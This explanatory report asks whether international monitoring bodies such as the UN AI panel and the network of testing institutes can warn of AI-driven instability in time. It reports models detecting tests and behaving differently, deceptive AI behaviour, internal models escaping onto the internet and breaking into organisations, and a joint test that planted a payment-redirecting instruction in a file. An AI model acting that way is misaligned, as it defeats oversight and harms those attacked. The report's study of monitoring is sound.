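# Can international monitoring bodies anticipate AI-driven instability?

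## What it means to anticipate AI-driven instability

Several international institutions now collect information about artificial intelligence (AI) and report on it to governments. They include a United Nations scientific panel, a network of state testing institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which tracks AI incidents, and the authorities that oversee financial stability. In 2026 it became a pressing question whether these institutions can warn of a serious disruption early enough for anyone to prevent or soften it. The UN panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, which found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The panel also described what is often called the evidence dilemma. Governments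 need scientific evidence to make good rules for AI, but the chance to act may pass before that evidence becomes conclusive, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for risk assessment and independent evaluation, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

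### Monitoring bodies and what they produce

An international monitoring body is an institution that serves several states and regularly gathers and assesses information about AI. It need not have the power to inspect premises or compel disclosure. The definition excludes national intelligence services, which serve one state, and AI companies' safety teams.

Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools and with little human supervision. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi* distinguishes agents, which act, from chatbots, which answer. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do.

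"Monitoring" is a loose word for at least six activities, and each yields a different product for a different user. Take AI systems that break into computer networks:

| Activity | What it produces | Mainly for | Applied to AI-assisted hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert assessment | A judgement of what researchers know, dispute and do not know | Governments setting general policy | A chapter on how much AI helps attackers, and how sure the experts are |
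| Surveillance | A continuing measurement, taken the same way each time | Analysts who need to see a departure from normal | A monthly count of break-ins that involved AI agents |
| Horizon scanning | A list of weak signals: early, ambiguous signs of change whose importance nobody has yet established | Planners choosing what to study or prepare for | A note that hobbyists have begun to link agents together to hunt for software flaws |
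| Forecasting | A probability or range for a defined outcome by a defined date, which someone can later score | Anyone whose decision turns on that outcome | A 30% chance that an agent passes a named hacking test by next June |
| Early warning | A judgement that harm is coming, while action can still help | A person or office able to act | A message to power-grid operators that attacks on their control software are likely within months |
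| Verification | A finding on whether a party keeps an agreed limit | The other parties to the agreement | Confirmation that a company has withheld a model from release as it promised |

One institution may do several of these at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency says its inspectors provide credible assurance that states are keeping their non-proliferation promises, which is verification. The inspectors can also provide warning by detecting a diversion of nuclear material early and alerting the world.

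Early warning is the only one of the six that fails outright if nobody listens. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, treats warning as a process that ends in an informed response: intelligence services communicate a threat in order to have an effect. Grabo (1987), in *Warning Intelligence*, drew the same line from thirty years as a warning analyst at the US Department of Defense. The decision-maker has to receive the warning, know that it is a warning, and trust its senders enough to act. By her test a long scientific assessment, however accurate, has warned nobody until some office reads it as a call to do something. Kanninen (2007), in *A Political Early Warning*, wanted to build that link into the UN itself. He proposed that a rotating group of independent scientists write an annual report on global threats, with a direct route to the General Assembly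 and, through Article 99 of the UN Charter, to the Security Council. (Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Council.)

### Four kinds of instability

AI-driven instability is a disruption of social, economic, political or international order in which AI is a substantial cause. A workable test is whether the disruption would have happened without AI at about the same time and on about the same scale. If so, AI was at most a minor cause. These disruptions fall into four kinds, which differ in speed and in who is in a position to anticipate them.

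A labour and economic shock begins when employers replace workers, or stop hiring them, faster than people can find other work. It unfolds over quarters and years and appears in payroll records and job advertisements, where an analyst can easily mistake it for an ordinary downturn. Financial disruption can happen much faster. Trading systems built on similar models may all respond to the same news by selling within minutes. A fall in the value of AI companies may also damage the banks and funds that lent to them, though more slowly.

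In a breakdown of public information and politics, fabricated recordings and automated persuasion spread until citizens no longer agree on basic facts, such as who won an election. Institutions that depend on that agreement then stop working. Private platforms hold much of the evidence.

A security crisis may be a cyberattack on a hospital system or a power grid, or a biological attack by people who got the expertise they lacked from an AI model. It may also be a confrontation between states, one of which fears its rival's lead in military AI, or a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. According to Xinhua, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said in July that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

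A bank run can involve AI without being AI-driven. Suppose depositors learn that their bank has made ruinous property loans, and they queue to withdraw their money. On the third day, someone circulates an AI-generated video of the chief executive boarding a plane. The video may hasten the collapse by a few hours, but the bank was already failing, so AI is at most a minor cause. If the bank had been sound and the video alone had started the run, the video would have been a substantial cause. If monitors count every case of the first kind as AI-driven, most of the AI-driven crises they report will be ordinary ones.

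### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence services distinguish between strategic and tactical warning, and the distinction also applies to AI. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of harm is becoming likely, without a specific time, place or actor: "AI agents will probably be able to break into well-defended company networks within a year." Tactical warning describes a particular event in enough detail to prevent or contain it: "This group will use this model against this hospital on Friday."

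Those definitions follow *Strategic Warning* (Davis 2003), a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center. Grabo instead distinguished tactical from strategic warning by timing. In her definition, tactical warning comes when an attack is under way or about to begin, and strategic warning comes while leaders can still take countermeasures. For armies, the two distinctions mostly agree, because details tend to emerge late. They can differ for AI. A tester who finds a specific flaw in a specific model may have months to get it fixed, so the warning is both detailed and early.

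Davis thought it unrealistic to expect warning services to prevent every surprise, because attackers learn, conceal their plans and improvise. He therefore made limiting damage the goal, with accurate prediction as one means to it. Someone who doesn't know when a burglar will come can still fit better locks and an alarm. In some fields, tactical warning is scarce for reasons beyond attackers' secrecy and adaptation. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) points out that geopolitical crises are rare, which leaves little data to learn from, and that they often depend on individual decisions. Its example is the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. An analyst could have judged the region unstable but could hardly have identified him in advance.

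Warnings can fail even when the evidence exists. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic account of why. Before the attack of December 1941, American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes and could usually predict Japan's moves. But several agencies each held only some of the evidence, and the pieces that pointed to Hawaii, which she called signals, lay among many others that pointed to Siberia or the south, which she called noise. In passages collected in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), she insists that the signals look clear only in hindsight, and that the evidence of the time also supported the wrong interpretations. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword to *Pearl Harbor*, added a bureaucratic cause. In an extract in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he writes that government surprise includes responsibility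 so ambiguously delegated "that action gets lost".

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders and only secondarily from analysts who miss data, and that no reorganisation can prevent them. Leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. The usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. Grabo rejected the view that failures can't be prevented and blamed weak analysis more often than weak collection, though she agreed that a warning is useless if nobody acts on it.

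The attacks of 11 September 2001 support Betts's argument. Davis concludes from the public record that intelligence services gave strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and that officials believed it. In his account, they still did not take protective measures on the scale required because the measures were costly and unpopular. One case cannot settle the matter, and the literature is skewed towards disasters because, as Grabo noted, a warning that averts an attack seldom attracts notice. But if Betts is even partly right, a monitoring body that spends its whole budget on better data is neglecting the larger problem of getting officials to act on warnings.

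The comparison with AI has limits because warning theory was developed for enemies who plan in secret. Nobody plans a labour shock, so monitors have no deception to see through, but they also have no mobilisation to watch for. Loss of control is closer to the military case because an AI system might mislead the people who test it. In July, Bengio referred to growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour.

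Whatever the threat, a warning is an assessment of probability, as Grabo wrote. She reported that words such as "likely" or "possibly" mean quite different things even to colleagues who have discussed the same evidence. Some services tried to assign numbers to such words, with "probable" meaning 60 to 90 per cent, but met resistance. Leaders, however, want to wait until no doubt remains. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War that policymakers who plan around receiving an unambiguous warning gain a false sense of security.

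### The warning chain and the lead-time condition

A warning works only if each of six steps succeeds. Something changes and leaves a trace (signal). A monitor notices the trace (detection) and judges what it means and how likely the harm is (assessment). The monitor tells someone with the power to act (warning), that person chooses what to do (decision), and others carry it out (action).

Each link also takes time. Lead time is the interval between the first usable sign of a harm and the harm itself. For a warning to be useful,

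lead time > detection delay + assessment delay + decision delay + action delay.

The right-hand side is the response time, with delivery of the warning counted as part of the decision delay. In a 1979 paper reprinted by Zarate and Sokolski, Albert Wohlstetter, Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter reached an equivalent rule for nuclear inspection. They counted usable warning time from the moment an observer can reliably tell the signal from the noise. In the terms above, usable warning time is lead time minus the detection and assessment delays, and it must exceed the time needed to decide and act.

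In a hypothetical case, a company's evaluation shows that a new model can exploit flaws in the software of hospital equipment, and criminals will use such a model to shut down hospitals 120 days later. The result takes 20 days to reach a monitoring body, which needs 45 days to confirm it. Ministers then take 40 days to decide, and hospitals take 60 days to install repairs. The total is 165 days, so the repairs arrive 45 days late even though the monitoring body made no mistakes. If ministers had agreed beforehand which test result would trigger repairs, their decision would take 5 days, and if hospitals had rehearsed the installation, it would take 40. The repairs would then be finished in 110 days, 10 days before the attacks, without the monitoring body working faster or knowing more.

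In practice, nobody knows the lead time in advance. A monitoring body and the governments it serves can measure and shorten only their own delays, and the technology changes while they deliberate. If the complexity of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel estimates, then by the end of a 165-day response they could handle tasks roughly 1.7 to 2.6 times as complex as those that prompted the alarm.

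Nuclear safeguards show how hard the condition is to meet even with inspectors on site. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's working rule that the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into weapon components, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. If the alarm came at the very end of that period, the components would be finished and there would be no time left to decide on a response. According to the 1979 paper, a country that lawfully stocks separated plutonium may be days or hours from a bomb, too close for any feasible inspection system to give timely warning. American scientists assembled the first nuclear device in 26 hours, including a break for sleep. A dangerous AI capability that a company already has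 poses a similar problem. Misusing it may take only hours, so a useful warning has to come while the capability is still being developed.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a warning followed by a harmful event. A miss is a harmful event that no warning preceded, and a false alarm is a warning that no harmful event follows. The fourth outcome, when there is neither a warning nor an event, is also correct, but nobody gets credit for it. For a given quality of evidence, a monitor who warns on weaker signs will miss fewer events but raise more false alarms. Timing makes the choice harder. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell model an analyst who has seen some signals and must either alert her superior now or wait to learn more while the situation develops.

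A monitor deciding whether to warn should weigh the stakes as well as the odds. Grabo supposed that if commanders had been told in early December 1941 of even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, they would probably have dispersed the fleet. A precaution that would fully prevent a loss is worth its cost once the probability of the loss exceeds the cost divided by the size of the loss. If the precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 50, the threshold is 2 per cent. A monitor who follows this rule will give good advice but raise many false alarms, and recipients tire of those. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, so a series of sound warnings looked false, and by May 1940 the French and Dutch had stopped believing them.

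That episode also shows how badly a simple tally can mislead, since the early warnings were correct when issued. Prevention also distorts the count. If the hospitals in the invented case finish their repairs in time and the criminals give up, the record shows a warning and no attack, just as it would after a false alarm. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) therefore places warning outcomes on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. To place an AI monitor on that spectrum, a reviewer would need its dated warnings and a record of who received them and what those people then did.

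## Scientific panels and expert networks

Expert panels review other researchers' published work and seldom take new measurements. Their members judge how reliable the research is and agree on a text that governments can use. The value of that text as a warning depends on who chose the members, what evidence they accept, how they resolve disagreements and how often they publish. Each choice involves a trade-off. Governments find it harder to dismiss experts they appointed themselves, but they may appoint people for their nationality or discretion. A panel that accepts only peer-reviewed studies makes fewer mistakes but learns about new systems later.

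### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, as states had promised in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The Secretary-General shortlists candidates and the member states appoint them. When the Assembly approved the first 40 members in February 2026, Guterres said the panel would let every country "engage on an equal footing", as Euronews (2026) reported. They first met on 3 March and released their preliminary report 120 days later. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for a UN meeting of governments in New York that May.

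The resolution also allows thematic briefs between the annual reports. The first, in September, dealt with AI agents that had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. The membership therefore reflects the world's states much better than where developers build frontier models. At least two members work for AI developers. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú inteligenciu* names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, and gives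 the members' term as three years.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government". That rule would have excluded many of the people who understand notable AI models, since they work for the private companies that produced 91 per cent of those models in 2025. But it isn't clear that the UN gained much by leaving the rule out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced in July that its members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any company. Those terms do not clearly allow members to share an employer's unpublished test results, so the panel may appear to have conflicts of interest without having gained any inside knowledge.

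The panel's mandate is to document where scientists agree and disagree, and to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its members can tell governments that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, but they can't tell a government to hold back a release. In practice this distinction is unclear, since the July text includes a call for legal incentives to build safer systems and a suggestion that the UN could host a permanent dialogue with developers. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the panel's questions were political from the start, because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves a view of what AI is for.

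### What the July report covered

The central finding of the *Preliminary Report* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI models, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. A single study found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, but newspapers reported this rate for AI tasks in general.

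Measurement is falling behind because companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can also detect testing and may behave differently during it. The panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

It covered the four kinds of instability very unevenly. On labour, it compared a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect. It took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, and said research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects.

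On public information, the panel reported 82 deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, and experiments in which false claims persuaded people as effectively as true ones. The panel believes researchers still poorly understand how such effects on individuals add up to a loss of social cohesion. Its evidence on hacking was firmer. The best score on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, had risen from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year.

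The panel says little about finance. It charted investment by the largest cloud companies, about $650 billion a year at the early 2026 rate, beside the revenue of leading AI companies, about $73 billion. It treated the figures as signs of speed and concentration, but did not examine what would happen to lenders if the revenue failed to catch up. It lists financial markets as a possible subject for later briefs.

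The panel named seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks add up across an economy
- effects on the labour market
- the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- environmental costs
- the global supply chain for AI
- whether existing governance instruments work
- effects on individuals and on society as a whole

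If the panel issues no warning about jobs or biological weapons, that doesn't mean the risks are low, because the panel has said it can't judge them.

The panel can't study military AI. Resolution 79/325 limits its activities to "the non-military domain", and the panel reads this as also excluding the military side of chemical and biological risks. It therefore can't assess autonomous weapons or confrontation between states over AI, which is one of the fastest and most dangerous kinds of crisis. The boundary is awkward because so many capabilities have both civilian and military uses. For example, the panel cites an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An army's hackers could use such a model as readily as a software company could, but the panel may assess only the civilian uses.

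### The panel's independence and its donors

Researchers at Umeå University questioned the panel's independence a week after its report appeared. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and that it does not publish declarations of members' interests. The paper adds that none of this is evidence of capture.

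The dispute intensified on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to a disclosure by The Guardian quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a partisan American outlet. This does not establish that the panel's similarly named donor, the Omidyar Network Fund, held those shares.

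A conflict of interest is a reason to demand disclosure, but it is far from proof that a donor altered a finding. The July text is highly critical of AI companies, which is slight evidence against capture. But donors could also influence a panel by keeping subjects off its agenda, and outsiders cannot see which subjects were left out. The UN could publish itemised accounts and members' declarations at little cost, and these would settle more than further assurances of independence.

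Tucker and colleagues' second criticism, which matters more for warning, is that the panel objects to developers assessing themselves but relies on evidence from developers. For example, the panel's account of Mythos, an Anthropic model that discovered flaws in widely used software, cites Anthropic's own announcement. It also draws on engineers at Mozilla, who fixed 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. That figure is better evidence because Mozilla uses the model but did not make it, though few outside organisations have had such access.

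### Other expert bodies

Other international groups assessed AI before the UN panel did. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The UN Secretary-General has had a small Scientific Advisory Board since 2023, and the OECD convenes expert groups on specific AI questions. People most often compare these groups to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988.

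| Body | Who picks the experts | Scope | Who settles the text | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Secretary-General shortlists, General Assembly appoints | All non-military AI | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and organisers recruit writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | The writers, after advisers comment | Yearly, with shorter updates |
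| Scientific Advisory Board | Secretary-General | All science and technology | The board | As need arises |
| OECD expert groups | OECD staff, from governments, companies, universities and civil society | One topic per group, such as incidents or future risks | The group and OECD staff, often with approval by a committee of member states | As each project ends |
| IPCC | Governments nominate, a scientific bureau selects | Climate change | Authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary | A full assessment every five to seven years |

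The International AI Safety Report has the longest record of the AI assessments, and it has already had trouble staying current. Its writers finished the first full edition in early December 2024. Before it was published in January 2025, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note at the front. The writers then issued two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

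It is narrower than the UN panel's report, which covers education, agriculture, children's rights and language as well as catastrophic risk in about sixty pages. A minister who wants to know what might go wrong soon will find the answer faster in the narrower document. The UN panel's advantage is that the General Assembly appointed it, which gives countries without an AI industry a formal stake in its conclusions.

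When the two bodies issue the same warning, they are often repeating one reading of the evidence, so their agreement gives governments weaker confirmation than it may appear to. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and he was also among the first members of the Secretary-General's board. The UN panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, including for its account of the evidence dilemma and its judgement that safety depends on developers' goodwill.

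### How far the climate model applies

Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, treat the IPCC as a blueprint for assessing AI risks. The IPCC has produced repeated assessments under great uncertainty and has given governments a common set of facts from which to negotiate. The UN panel on AI adopted the IPCC's principle of being relevant to policy without prescribing it.

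Much of the IPCC's authority comes from governments approving its Summary for Policymakers line by line, because a government that has approved a sentence can hardly disown it afterwards. Tucker and colleagues regard this approval as the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, since states can bargain over the wording. They found it unclear whether states review the AI panel's texts in a similar way, and the panel's July report carries a disclaimer that it represents no government's views. The AI panel could therefore publish four months after its first meeting, but no government is bound to what it wrote.

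The evidence differs even more. Public agencies run most of the weather stations, tide gauges and satellites that climate scientists rely on, and anyone can check the records, whereas companies hold much of the evidence on frontier models. Climate scientists can also use well-tested physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but no comparable theory links the computing power used to train a model to its dangerous capabilities. AI models, unlike glaciers, may also behave differently when they are being tested.

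The two panels also report to governments in different positions. IPCC reports go to members of a climate treaty, who meet every year and have to account for their emissions. The AI panel's report went to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where governments hold discussions but have no obligations to each other. Even an AI panel that copied the IPCC exactly would lack a treaty under which governments could act on its reports.

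### Does consensus help a warning?

The main argument for consensus is that it makes a panel's findings credible. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such scientific bodies depend on a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence. Bodies lose their authority when they fail to keep that balance. When experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel jointly state that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, no government can easily dismiss the statement as a rival's propaganda. This should shorten the decision stage of the warning chain, because ministers don't have to argue over whose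 scientists to believe.

The drafting of the July report gives little support to critics who say that consensus makes warnings late. Members took four months, and their chart of test scores runs to the spring of 2026. The delay came earlier, in the studies they were reading. They reported that agents outperform human researchers on tasks of up to two hours on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but cautioned that newer systems had improved, so the results were "a floor, not a ceiling". A panel that waits for published studies will always describe models somewhat older than those in use, however quickly its members agree.

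The same rule affected the IPCC's projections of sea-level rise. Its 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica, because the published literature gave no basis for estimating it. The IPCC stated this omission openly, but many people who used the range probably took 59 centimetres as a ceiling. The next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate of the acceleration and put the top of the range for the end of the century at 82 centimetres.

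The UN panel was willing to write that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but consensus seems to have made its statements less precise. Forty people can agree more readily on wording that doesn't say who does what. The panel's outlook for AI has short-term, medium-term and long-term stages, with self-improving agents in the last, but it gives no dates for any of them. The panel also assigns no probability to a catastrophe and names no office that should prepare for one. A reviewer could therefore never score these statements as hits or misses, and an official could assume that someone else was responsible for acting on them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, found a similar problem in the panel's definition of AI, which revises earlier OECD and EU wording in a way that makes the people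 who design and build the systems less visible.

Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, contrary to its mandate. The complaint applies less to economics, where the panel set out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply. It also reported a survey in which economists, AI researchers and professional-standard forecasters gave numerical estimates. It offered nothing similar for loss of control or biological attack, where scientists disagree at least as widely.

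Each of the panel's 40 members could privately estimate the chance of a defined event by a defined date, and the panel could publish all the estimates without reconciling them. Publishing them would not prescribe policy or require members to agree, and it would record the views of any minority who saw a danger early. The panel could then reserve consensus for describing the evidence, where it is most useful.

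### Proposals for a standing observatory

A panel of part-time experts is poorly placed to notice changes from the past month, even with thematic briefs. Several proposals would add continuous monitoring. In 2023 Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, proposed a Global AI Observatory modeled on the IPCC. Its staff would keep a standard international database of incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest effects, collect figures on spending and use, and publish a yearly report. Like the UN panel, it would inform governments and leave regulation to them.

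In a paper for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and colleagues, with contributors from universities and from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, call for a global safety framework centred on the UN. They observe that no agile, coordinated mechanism yet exists for responding to AI risks across borders. They propose borrowing inspection and technical assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, scientific assessment from the IPCC, dispute settlement from the World Trade Organization, and epidemic reporting from the World Health Organization. For a network that tracks technology across borders, the most useful precedent they cite may be the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to report an accident immediately if the radiation could affect other countries. A comparable duty for AI would bring news to a monitor within days, whereas panels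 now have to wait for published studies.

Governments are also competing over who would run such a body. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the United States has promoted a network of government testing institutes. Two bodies with different members might each have only part of the evidence, as American agencies did before Pearl Harbor.

The larger obstacle is access to data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI favours continuous measurement of how AI systems behave after release, but notes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage without compromising their customers' privacy. Nobody can monitor the use of open-weight models in the same way, because anyone can download them and run them privately. The panel also expects the economic effects of AI to remain hard to measure unless national statistical offices get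 more data from developers. An observatory without a right to developers' data would mostly collect the published studies that the panels already read.

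## Access to developers, incident reports and formal alerts

A frontier model usually exists inside a company for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. In that time the developer learns what the model can do and decides how much of this to publish. Economists call this information asymmetry, in which one party knows something that another party needs and cannot observe. The asymmetry is greatest for a monitoring body that reads only published work.

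Suppose a company finds in January that a model in training can break into hospital networks. It releases the model in April with a short summary of its tests. University researchers run their own tests over the summer and post a paper in September, and an expert panel cites it the following March. By then the finding is fourteen months old, whereas the criminals in the earlier hospital example needed 120 days.

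Developers can also be slow to learn what their models have done. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find these break-ins, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). A monitor that receives only a developer's conclusions will miss whatever the developer failed to look for. To look for such incidents itself, it needs access to the model or logs of its actions.

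Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A full account of how a model exploits a software flaw would help attackers as well as monitors. Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method but would withhold sensitive material on weapons and hacking, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

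Access to developers helps monitoring bodies most in anticipating security crises, because most of the evidence on jobs and finance is in employers' payrolls and banks' loan books.

### Testing before release

Government institutes that test AI models launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists ten founding members, from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

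A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the members' joint work, which is mostly working out how to measure AI models.

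They have run at least three joint tests. An early one examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The European Commission reported that the third dealt with AI agents and that the members published its results to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

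Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of private data. The testers gave two models 158 tasks, half on each risk, in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money could move. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and human annotators also judged it to find out how far automatic grading could be trusted. Britain led a separate part on hacking.

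Seah and colleagues do not name the two models, one large and closed to outside inspection, the other smaller and open. They say the problems of method mattered more to them than the results, so nobody could use the exercise as a warning about a particular product. It was more like several laboratories weighing the same sample to see whether their scales agree. This will help when one institute later reports an alarming result and the others have to decide whether to believe it.

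The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice. The guidance explains how outside evaluators can set objectives, keep results comparable and get a model to show its full ability. France's institute added advice on what to test when money and time are short. It recommends first establishing which decision the test will inform, who will make that decision and what result would change it. An evaluator who follows this advice knows whom to warn, and which results would call for a warning, before seeing any results.

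Membership of the network does not give an institute the right to see a company's model. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-funded of the government testers, gets models before release under its own voluntary agreements with developers. Even then, a tester may lack the time or tools to learn much, a problem that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises.

### How Britain lost access and regained it

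On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which it restricted to approved partners because of security concerns. The British institute had not been able to test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

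The exclusion then widened. The two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. According to ITPro, Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies to keep new models from the British testers until American authorities had examined them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

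The US government had already been moving in this direction. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump signed an order in June creating a voluntary scheme for evaluation and early access. Later that month, the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 while the government approved customers one at a time. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim took this as the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models.

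Testers in the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so the US government could examine the model, but its allies could not. There is a case for the American position, because a model that can find flaws in American software becomes more dangerous with every organisation that can use it. But any international body that relied on British findings would have lost its source of information on the models that the US government considered most sensitive.

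The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would again test leading models before release (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). By then the models released on 22 September had been available for almost three weeks.

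According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under test, but the announcement did not list them all. It is therefore unclear whether the institute has since examined Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

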